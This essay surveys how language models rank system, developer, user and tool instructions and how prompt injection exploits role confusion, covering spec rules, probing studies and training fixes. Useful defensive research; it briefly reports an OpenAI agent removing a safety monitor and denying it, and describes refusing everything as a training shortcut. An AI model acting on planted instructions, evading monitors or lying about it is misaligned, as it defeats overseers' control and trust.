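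Before replying, the model should collect all the instructions in the *Model Spec* and all those in plain, unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction has the authority level of the section or message it comes from. The model should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of an applicable higher-level one. It should also drop those that a later message at the same level contradicts or makes irrelevant, and those that look like mistakes. It should follow the rest and admit if it can't do something.

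So authority comes first, and recency decides between equals. If $L$ is an instruction's level, with larger numbers for more authority, and $t$ is its position in the conversation, then in a conflict $i$ beats $j$ if

$$L_i > L_j \quad\text{or}\quad (L_i = L_j \ \text{and}\ t_i > t_j).$$

This is less mechanical than the formula suggests. The model still has to judge whether two instructions conflict, which depends on what their writers meant. It also has to guess whether a new message changes the subject or continues the old one. When in doubt, it should assume that the earlier context still matters.

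Tool messages have no authority because anyone may have written their contents. If agents obeyed instructions on web pages, anyone with a website could direct every agent that visited it. Assistant messages have no authority either, which is less obvious because they usually contain the model's own words. But developers can write them too, and OpenAI doesn't want a model's earlier messages to influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Otherwise a user could get the model to say something careless and then make it treat that statement as a rule.

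Text without authority can still inform the reply, as when a tool result gives a museum's opening hours. A more trusted party can also give such text authority. If the user writes "follow the setup steps in this file", the steps have authority because the user asked the model to follow them.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* rejects the alternative of training models to do whatever seems best for society, because OpenAI would then be settling moral questions for everyone. Ranking instructions allows a small number of fixed rules to sit above a large number of defaults that people may change. This limits OpenAI's moral judgements but doesn't remove them, since the company still writes the fixed rules.

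### The maths tutor

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) includes a simple example of a conflict between developer and user instructions. The developer instructs the model to act as a maths tutor and help without giving away the answer. The user asks for just the answer to $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$, "pretty please".

The developer tells the model to act as a tutor, to help, and not to give the answer. The user asks it to solve the equation and give only the answer. No root or system rule concerns quadratic equations, so all the developer's instructions apply. "Just give me the answer" conflicts with one of them, so the model ignores it and treats the request to solve the equation as a request for help. A good reply therefore factors the left side into $(x+1)(x+1)$ and asks which value of $x$ makes it zero, because replying "$x = -1$", though correct, would break the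 developer's rule.

Now suppose that there is no developer message, and that a student starts the conversation by asking the model to be a tutor who never gives away answers. Later, the student asks for the answer. Both instructions are at the user level, so the later one takes precedence and the model should reply "$x = -1$". The wording could be the same as in the previous example, but the correct reply is reversed because the tutoring instruction now comes from the user rather than the developer.

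The developer's ban still holds if an earlier assistant turn contains a promise to reveal the answer after one attempt, or if a web search returns a page whose writer insists that good tutors show the full solution, because assistant turns and search results have no authority. A second developer message allowing full solutions would override the ban, because the later message takes precedence when both are at the same level.

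### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document reorganised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of instructions by authority, was fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

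The most visible change is that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". According to OpenAI's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), it made the change because the model has a broader range of uses. In the 2025 version, "model" and "assistant" were near-synonyms. The new wording makes it easier to distinguish the model from the role it fills, although OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason.

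Some smaller changes matter more for agents. Models now often have memories of earlier conversations, which can suggest what a user would like. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a preference inferred from these memories never overrides an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. So if a developer asks for formal replies, the model should stay formal even if the user seems to like jokes. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule that GPT shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden part or acting indirectly. Without such a rule, an agent that isn't allowed to delete files could ask another agent to delete them.

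Another new rule is at the root level. GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent in a simulated market that merely suspects the market is fake should therefore behave as if it weren't. OpenAI moved its general principle on controlling side effects in the other direction, from root down to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. (Mowshowitz was sad about this, but also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the move changes little in practice.)

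The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they don't fully behave that way yet. In March OpenAI explained that the document usually runs up to three months ahead of the models, that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation, and that a model may learn to do the right thing for reasons that don't hold in other situations. Constantin (2026) gives a recent example in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

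### Anthropic's principals

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 starts with who gives instructions rather than which message contains them. The three kinds of "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, are Anthropic, operators and users. Operators, whom OpenAI would call developers, are the companies and individuals who build on Claude, and they usually write the system message. Anthropic rarely takes part in a conversation, and Claude should be suspicious of messages that claim to come from it.

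Trust generally decreases in that order, but Anthropic doesn't treat the order as strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and a user more like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. It can follow an operator's odd instruction without being given a reason if a legitimate business might plausibly have one, but it should give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn Claude against users. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. In the maths tutor example, this approach leads to much the same reply as OpenAI's procedure, since a tutoring company has an obvious reason to hold back answers.

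The constitution also covers conversations among AIs. An operator or user can be another AI, because the role depends on its position in the conversation. When Claude directs subagents, which are other copies or models working on parts of a task, it acts as their operator or user. Claude should treat what they send back as information, not instructions, and do the same with documents, search results and messages from agents working for somebody else. If an agent without the authority to approve an action passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself.

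Anthropic and OpenAI treat a subagent's result the same way when it comes back in a tool message. Their rules could differ when another agent's words arrive in a user message. OpenAI's default gives unquoted text there the authority of a user. Anthropic's approach leaves Claude more room to notice that the speaker is, for example, the other side in a negotiation rather than someone it works for. Because Anthropic's approach relies more on judgement and less on the role label, it should handle unusual arrangements better but be harder to predict.

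Mowshowitz sees a similar difference between the two documents as a whole. OpenAI's consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. Anthropic seems to combine the two views of roles, since it ranks the parties and relies on the model's trained character to apply the ranking sensibly.

### Training on conflicts that a script can grade

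It would seem easy to teach a ranking by reinforcement learning. Developers generate conversations with conflicting instructions and reward the model when it follows the right one. In *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, OpenAI describes three ways in which this goes wrong:

- The model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, even though it knows which of them has priority. The training then punishes it for the wrong thing.
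- Some conflicts are subtle or a matter of opinion. Another model usually does the grading, and it makes mistakes.
- The model may find a shortcut. The classic one is to refuse nearly everything, which never breaks a rule and is no use to anyone.

IH-Challenge, the training dataset that OpenAI built in response, uses very simple tasks. A message in a more trusted role contains an instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a message in a less trusted role is designed to make the model break it. A short Python script checks whether the reply obeys the instruction, so there is no grader to fool. OpenAI chose the tasks so that no single trick would earn a high reward on all of them.

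OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. Higher scores are better on every test here:

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TensorTrust attacks, system against user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust attacks, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
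| Avoiding needless refusals, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The results in the first two rows are impressive for such plain training data. If the scores are shares of conversations, the model went from getting about one conflict in six wrong to one in twenty. It also improved on tasks very different from yes-or-no tasks. When OpenAI put safety rules in the system message, GPT-5 Mini-R followed them more often without becoming less helpful overall, and it was better at ignoring malicious instructions in tool outputs.

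The third row fits less well with the idea that the model learned a ranking. A model that had learned a general rule about levels should have improved on every pair, but this one didn't improve at all on conflicts between system and developer messages. OpenAI doesn't explain this. One possibility is that the model mainly learned to resist instructions from users and tools. System and developer messages both look like standing instructions from somebody in charge, so learning to resist users and tools wouldn't help it choose between them.

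The last two rows come from a table that OpenAI headed "No capability regressions". The heading is fair for science and mathematics, but the trained model won fewer chat comparisons and got a lower preference score. Training it to rank instructions more firmly may therefore have made it somewhat less pleasant to talk to. GPT-5 Mini is a small model, and OpenAI has released several stronger ones since, so these effects may well be larger or smaller today.

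### What ranking predicts about behaviour

If models have learned the ranking, moving an instruction from one role to another should affect their behaviour when instructions conflict, and hardly at all otherwise. Suppose a system message asks for replies in French and the user doesn't object. The model should reply as it would if the user had asked for French, because the compatible examples of Wallace and colleagues train models to do so. If the user then asks for English, the model should keep replying in French if the system message asked for it, but switch if the earlier request came from the user. The persona account gives no particular reason to expect this pattern, so experiments that move instructions between roles can help distinguish the two accounts.

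On this view, how far back an instruction appears should matter only when it conflicts with another of equal authority. A developer's rule at the start of a coding agent's context should be as firm after 200 tool calls as after two, even if it is by then a tiny part of the text. If the user's own instructions conflict, the agent should follow the latest.

Experimenters who simulate agents may not think much about which message describes a character, but under this view the choice affects whether other agents can change it. Suppose a developer message describes the ruthless trader, and the other traders' words arrive as user messages. Appeals for mercy shouldn't change the character, because they have less authority than the description. But if the description is in the first user message, a later message such as "let's all play fair" has the same authority and is more recent. Taken literally,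 the ranking then lets every other trader rewrite the character. Quoting the traders' words would prevent this, since quoted text has no authority.

The tone of a text shouldn't affect its authority either. A web page that reads like a request from the user should have no more influence over an agent than a page of football scores, as long as both arrive in tool messages. The model therefore has to go by the role label. In ordinary training data, though, the label nearly always comes with other signs, such as a system message's formal style and its position at the top, and a model that relied on those signs instead would usually get the same reward.

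## The view that models recognise roles by style and position more than by label

User messages tend to be questions or requests, and a model's own reasoning has a clipped style that few people use. A model could therefore identify the speaker without using the labels, much as a reader can usually follow a play with the speakers' names crossed out.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models generally recognise roles more by style and position than by label. It finds that when a text's label and style point to different roles, models mostly go by the style, which it calls role confusion. If this is right, a model could rank the roles exactly as its developer wants and still follow the wrong instruction, because it has misjudged which role the instruction came from.

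Other researchers had already moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. The model may not have detected the change of role, or it may have detected it but not applied the ranking of roles. Ye and colleagues looked at the model's activations to find out which.

### How a role probe works

A role probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations at one token and estimates which role the token belongs to. A probe trained on real chats, where every token already has a role label, might learn to spot questions without learning anything about the labels, because text labelled as the user's usually also sounds like a user wrote it.

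Ye and colleagues avoided this by using 250 passages unrelated to chat, each up to 1,024 tokens long, from large collections of web pages and similar material. They wrapped each passage in the markers for five roles in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave 1,250 sequences. They counted reasoning as a role because many formats give it its own markers. They ran the sequences through the model and recorded the activations at every token of the passages, but not at the markers. A model computes the activations at each token partly from the tokens before it, so a marker at the start can affect the activations at every later token.

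The classifier is a logistic regression. If $h$ is the list of activations at a token in some layer, the probability it gives to role $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}.$$

Training fits a list of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role. Dividing by the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

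Suppose one of the passages, about baking bread, occurs five times with exactly the same words, once under each label. Words like "flour" then can't help identify the role, and a classifier that used only the words would be right one time in five. A classifier can do better only by using the trace of the marker.

A probe could still have identified the roles by position, because an assistant's answer comes after its reasoning. Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length into the reasoning before the answer, and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles. They also accepted a probe only if it could identify the roles in real conversations, although its training data contained none.

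### A conversation about tomatoes

The most detailed test used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, and a short conversation about gardening. A beginner asks how to grow tomatoes, and then whether to grow them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. Before each answer, the model writes reasoning that starts with words such as "The user wants".

Ye and colleagues ran the same words through the model with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole conversation inside one user message. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to each text's original role.

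| Original role of the text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Even when everything was labelled as user text, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%. The result in the middle column, where the text had no markers, is perhaps stranger, because the probe had learned only how markers change the activations for neutral text. Reasoning-like prose must therefore change the activations in much the same direction as the reasoning marker does.

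The results in the last column may only show that the model keeps track of who said what in a conversation pasted into a user message, as a good reader of a transcript would. The model could represent a sentence as the kind of thing an assistant says without mistaking it for something it said itself. The probe can't separate these two possibilities, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the roles it can assign, and "quoted assistant" isn't one of them.

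### User text inside tool messages

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with four open models and 200 conversations. The user messages came from real people, and each model wrote its own replies so that the assistant text would be in that model's usual style. This time the false label was "tool". If the label determined which role the models perceived, the user text would have had a Userness near 0% and a Toolness near 100%.

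| Model | Userness, labelled user | Userness, labelled tool | Toolness, labelled tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label had some effect, lowering Userness by 3 to 12 points, but the style of the text mattered far more. Replies in the assistant's style kept their role even better, with scores of 85% to 98% inside a tool message. The pattern was similar from the early layers to the late ones, so later layers didn't seem to correct the error. All four models are open and have at most about 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest current models.

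This kind of confusion also predicts when an agent will act on text that it should treat as data. Ye and colleagues found this in gpt-oss-20b, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports a similar result for newer Qwen and Gemma models, using a related score.

The result could matter a good deal when agents talk to each other. Each agent receives the other's words in user messages, but those words sound like an assistant because a model wrote them. If the tomato conversation is representative, an agent's internal record of who said what may be rather poor. Ye and colleagues also speculate, but haven't tested, that an enthusiastic product page in a tool message might make the agent more enthusiastic, and so more likely to recommend the product, even if the page contains no instructions.

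### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then asked whether the probe is more like a lever or a thermometer, meaning whether changing what it measures would change the model's behaviour or whether the measurement only predicts that behaviour.

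Mogford tested whether the probe's reasoning direction affects the model's behaviour by pushing the activations along it while leaving the text unchanged. The probe's score moved, but the behaviour hardly changed. Pushing along a direction built specifically to separate runs in which the model complied from those in which it refused barely changed behaviour either, so the method was too weak to show whether the reasoning direction does.

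A stronger method had the opposite problem. When Mogford replaced the activations for a whole stretch of text with those from a plainer rewording, compliance fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had just as large an effect. Two other findings give some support to the thermometer view. About 95% of the difference between the activations for the original and reworded texts lay outside the probe's directions, and the probe stopped predicting behaviour among texts in the same style. These results come from 16 prompts and one model, so they don't settle much, and Mogford doesn't claim that they do.

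Ye agreed that the probe's directions measure something downstream of whatever the model uses, but replied that the causal claim is about role confusion itself. The better evidence for that claim comes from experiments that keep a text fixed and vary only the surrounding words that declare its source. Both the probe's score and the model's behaviour changed with the declared source. A hidden third factor could explain these results only if it varied with the real labels, responded to declared ones and affected compliance, and Ye thinks such a factor would be role perception.

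This is a decent argument, but it uses a method from economics, instrumental variables, which assumes here that the surrounding words affect behaviour only by changing the perceived role. That is a strong assumption, because the words might also make the text stand out more or seem more relevant to the task.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, give another reason not to assume that a signal found in a model's activations causes its behaviour. They could predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, with 97% accuracy, whether it was about to follow the system message or a conflicting user message. They then tried to make it follow the system message more often on four kinds of conflict. The direction in the activations that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate from 13% to only 16%, while an average of four less accurate directions raised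 it to 53%.

Their behavioural results also suggest that labels aren't always weak. To control for order, they compared conflicts between a system and a user message with the same two instructions placed one after the other in a single user message. gpt-oss-20b, the model in which Ye and colleagues found that labels hardly registered, followed the first instruction 20 percentage points more often when it had the system label. Across eight models, the effect of the label ranged from plus 45 points to minus 29, so some models followed an instruction less often when it had the system label.

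### Shortcuts that models learn in training

A year before the work on probes, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They suspected that models trained to resist hostile user messages had learned what such messages look like but nothing about roles. The usual tests couldn't rule this out, because the hostile text was always in the user message during both training and testing.

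They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues, which was meant to teach the model the ranking of roles. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models with system messages that told them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for specific investment advice. A further sentence lifted the restriction, either in the user message or at the end of the system message. A model that went by role should refuse in the first case and comply in the second. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. The fine-tuned model barely distinguished the two cases on this test, refusing 99.8% and 99.2% of the time.

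In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues treated everything in the system message as an instruction and everything in the user message as data. The training examples were harmless but ambiguous. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 such examples. They then tested it with a system message that told it to guard a password and a user who tried to get the model to reveal it. The training included no such attempts, so the model couldn't succeed by recognising them.

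At first the training seemed to work. The untrained model had resisted four sets of test messages between 0% and 10% of the time, and the trained one resisted them between 33% and 90% of the time. But the trained model still failed on some easy cases, such as a user message that asked for a grammar check. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training data's system messages, so the model may have learned to treat this type of task as an instruction wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages, and the replies stayed largely the same.

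The fix was to add swapped examples to the training data, so that any task could appear in either role. This raised the scores to between 72% and 96%, but it also led to a new shortcut. When Wang and colleagues put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction, performance in one test dropped from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the instruction lowered performance much less.

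The meaning of the extra sentences might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues tried inserting empty tokens instead. They then inserted nothing and changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Both times, the model gradually failed as the instruction moved away from the start, just as it had with the extra sentences. It had apparently learned to treat the first few tokens as the instruction and to give all later tokens equal weight, regardless of their labels.

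Ye and colleagues later found signs of this inside gpt-oss-20b, which had not been through Wang's training. They stripped the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system message at the hundredth token. The probe gave that message a system score of about 5%, while whatever unlabelled text came first scored close to 100%. They checked this in only one model, and system messages differ a lot between developers. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of tokens alone gave an AUC of 0.59.

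On this view, a description of a ruthless trader in a simulated market should affect the model most when it comes at the very start of the context. If an experimenter puts two pages of market rules before it, the model should play the character less strongly. The ranking view gives no reason to expect this change, since the rules and the description are in the same system message.

### Giving every token a role

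Wang and colleagues think that models fall back on shortcuts because role markers are too weak a signal. A marker is only a few tokens at the edge of a message that may run to thousands. Training the markers' embeddings as well (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input) helped only a little, so the researchers looked for a signal that every token would carry.

Their method changes the position numbers. If the last system token has number $k$, the first user token normally gets $k+1$. They gave it $k+1+d$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512, and numbered the rest of the user message from there. The order within each message stays the same, but there is now a large gap between them. They fine-tuned two models on the original data, without the swapped examples, and compared the share of tests in which each held firm:

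| Test | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap improved results on most tests but worsened them on one. It also made the models less sensitive to sentences inserted before the main instruction, and had almost no downside on ordinary inputs. But a position number still doesn't identify a role, because token 600 may belong to the user in one conversation and to a long system message in another. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) objects more generally that position numbers encode where a token is, not who supplied it, and that markers made of ordinary tokens can be forged.

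Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added the role directly. Before a token enters the first layer, the model looks up its embedding. Wu and colleagues trained a second, tiny table with one vector for each of four sources (system, user, outside data and the model's own output) and added the two together:

$$e_m = E_{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E_{\text{seg}}[h_m].$$

Here $x_m$ is the $m$-th token and $h_m$ is the number the application supplies to identify its source. The word "delete" therefore has a slightly different embedding in a system message than on a web page. For a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this adds only 16,384 parameters.

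In one set of tests, the model ignored instructions planted in its data in 66.4% of cases with role embeddings, up from 50.6% with special markers. On a broader set, the average gain was up to 18.68 points, and the models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before or slightly better. Wu and colleagues tested models of 8 and 13 billion parameters in single-turn conversations, so they didn't test whether role embeddings still work in long ones.

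The signal from role embeddings may also fade in a model's later layers. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained six models on ordinary instructions, without any examples of conflict, and found no consistent benefit from Wu and colleagues' embeddings. A probe could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about the level seen in a model without role embeddings.

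Zverev and colleagues got better results by rotating the embeddings of data tokens. They took the numbers in pairs and turned each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, a quarter turn that needs no new parameters. The distinction between instructions and data then lasted much better through the layers. Their measure of separation compares how a model responds to a stray instruction in the instruction part of the input with how it responds to one in the data part. The rotation improved this measure by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over a model with special markers, usually with little change in how well the model performed its tasks.

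They also ran the kind of intervention Mogford had wanted for the probes. In a model trained with rotated embeddings for data and unrotated ones for instructions, they left a stray instruction in the data unrotated and changed nothing else. The model carried it out almost twice as often. This is good evidence that a model can use a role signal when its designers build one in, though we can infer little from it about what ordinary chat models use.

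In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) countered the fading signal by adding a role vector again at every layer. For planted instructions that a computer search had optimised against the model, this cut the success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with using markers or role embeddings only at the input.

Ye, who comments on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, expects that getting models to use such signals will be the hard part. Ye suspects that models learn most of their habits about roles in pre-training, where plenty of dialogue has a recognisable style but no reliable labels. Later training would then have to override clues that already work well.

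### The case for training on better conflicts

Another response is that the architecture doesn't need to change if the training examples are good enough. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report in *IH-Challenge* that OpenAI's training on simple conflicts raised average scores from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, some of them unlike the training data.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, designed a dataset that seems almost made to answer Wang and colleagues. Each example has two instructions that apply to each other. The system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the two operations, $s_i$ is the system message and $u_j$ the user message, then the right and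 wrong replies are

$$y^+ = T_i(u_j), \qquad y^- = T_j(s_i).$$

A short program computes both. Chen and colleagues used the pairs in both orders, so an operation that was the instruction in one example could be the data in another. The model therefore can't use the type of task to tell the instruction from the data. The training data also contains nothing that looks like an attack, so later gains are hard to explain as recognition of familiar attacks.

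They trained two models on 9,544 of these examples, then tested them on other kinds of conflict, including rules for games, instructions inside tool results, and messages in six languages. They measured resistance by dividing each model's score with a conflict by its score on the same task without one, so a model that gets 90% without a conflict and 45% with it has a resistance of 50%. Average resistance rose by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points in Gemma4-12B-it. In one case, the higher-priority instruction required Qwen to translate a French text into Korean, and the text contained a question about a biology experiment. Before the training, Qwen answered the question in Korean, but afterwards it translated it.

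The average score on tasks without conflicts hardly changed, rising by 1.7 points for Qwen and falling by 1.1 for Gemma. In a few categories resistance went above 100%, which means the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of overcorrection. They didn't test the models against opponents who adapt to the training.

These results are strong evidence that training on conflicts can generalise well beyond its own examples, but weaker evidence that the models learned to read the label. Swapping the instructions removes task type as a clue, but the system message still always comes before the user message. Wang and colleagues had also added swapped examples, and their model then relied on closeness to the start. In the new tests, too, the instruction with priority normally comes earlier, whether it is a system message before a user message or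 a user's request before a tool result. A model could do well on nearly all of these tests just by learning to apply the earlier instruction to the later text.

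## Whether an instruction works differently in the system message and the user message

An experiment can help distinguish the three views by placing the same instruction in either the system message or the user message and comparing the replies. If roles carry authority, the model should follow the instruction over a conflicting one more often when it is in the system message. The label alone should make little difference if models respond to style and position, or to what the words imply about the speaker.

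The system message comes first, so moving an instruction to the user message usually changes its position as well as its role label. Many published comparisons don't separate these two effects.

### Conflicts over formatting

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested models on conflicting instructions, using a script to check which one each response followed. They took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one instruction in the system message, and the task and the other instruction in the user message. They then swapped the two instructions, which made 1,200 conflicts in total. The swap matters because models follow some instructions more readily than others. For example, all six models followed the lowercase instruction more often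 than the capitals one when neither had priority.

The table shows how often each model obeyed a single instruction with no conflict, and how often it obeyed only the system message in a conflict. For the last column, the system message also told the model that it must always follow the instruction.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 10% | 12% |
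| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90% | 14% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 64% |

The two OpenAI models did best, probably because OpenAI had trained them on such conflicts. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 12% of its replies. Less than 1% of those replies followed the user's instruction, though about half satisfied neither instruction.

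Geng and colleagues also wrote a rule stating which instruction took priority, and tested it in both the system message and the user message. Five of the six models obeyed the priority instruction more often when the rule was in the user message. GPT-4o obeyed it 47% of the time with the rule in the user message and 37% with the rule in the system message. For most of the others the difference was only a few points, so the system label didn't seem to give the rule extra weight.

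### Authority in the wording

In a later version of *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the system role with social authority. To test social authority, they put two conflicting instructions in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to 90% of experts and a minority. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model followed the system message or the more authoritative source, excluding replies that satisfied neither instruction.

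| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social framing influences models more than the system and user roles do. They suggest that models learn about social hierarchies from pre-training data, which contains far more examples of them than post-training data contains of message roles.

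I would read the table more cautiously.

The researchers varied both the order of the instructions and which one was attributed to the authoritative source, so a model that ignored the framing should follow the authoritative source 50% of the time. The CEO's name hardly affected Qwen, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO. Only the majority framing clearly worked on all three models.

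The system instruction always came first and the user's instruction always came last, right after the task. A model that always followed the latest instruction would therefore score 0% for the system message, so 50% isn't a neutral score. Qwen's rise from 14% to 54% could come largely from removing this disadvantage of position.

### Swapping instructions and controlling for order

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested 41 pairs of instructions on eight models, again swapping which instruction went in the system message. Each model followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time, but when two conflicted, the models followed the one in the system message anywhere from 10% to 96% of the time. The study's baseline condition had both instructions in one user message.

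The system label's effect was 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, 19 for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B, and about zero for the smallest, E2B. It was negative for Qwen2.5-7B (−15) and two Llama models (−26 and −29), so the label may have weakened instructions in those models.

Another possible explanation for the negative results is that the Llama models were reacting to the instructions being split across two messages, and not to the system label. The comparison holds the order fixed but moves the instructions from one message into two. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) shows that this split matters even when neither message is a system message. When two conflicting instructions shared one user message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the same instructions were in separate user messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

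### A re-test on newer models

In a paper from October 2026, Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from three families, with reasoning switched on and off where possible. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give incompatible instructions, and the researchers reviewed the scenarios. In one, the system message, the user, a tool result and a saved note each give a different instruction for capitalising field names. A program checked which instruction each reply followed, and the percentages exclude replies that followed none.

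The table compares a system message with an ordinary message (a user message, tool result or saved note). In each case, the message comes first and conflicts with something later. For gpt-oss, the "system message" is a developer message.

| Model family | Ordinary message wins | System message wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11–31% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19–40% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 42–49% | 63–76% |

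If only position mattered, the two columns would be about the same. For gpt-oss the system message clearly does better, which fits OpenAI's training, but for Qwen 3 it does worse. When replies in which the model took no action also count, the system message wins only 51% of the time for the larger gpt-oss model and 35% for the smaller one.

Laddha and colleagues also tested the same text in the system message and in a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the text less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. The placement of the tool definitions, rather than the system role itself, may explain this drop. Chat templates write those definitions into the system or developer turn, so an instruction in the system message sits beside them, while one in the user message comes after them. In formatting tasks, which had no tools,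 the drop disappeared, and gpt-oss followed the text 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the developer message.

The role label had its clearest effect when the instruction came last. In that position, gpt-oss followed a developer message 88% of the time, but followed the same words in a user message 54% to 63% of the time.

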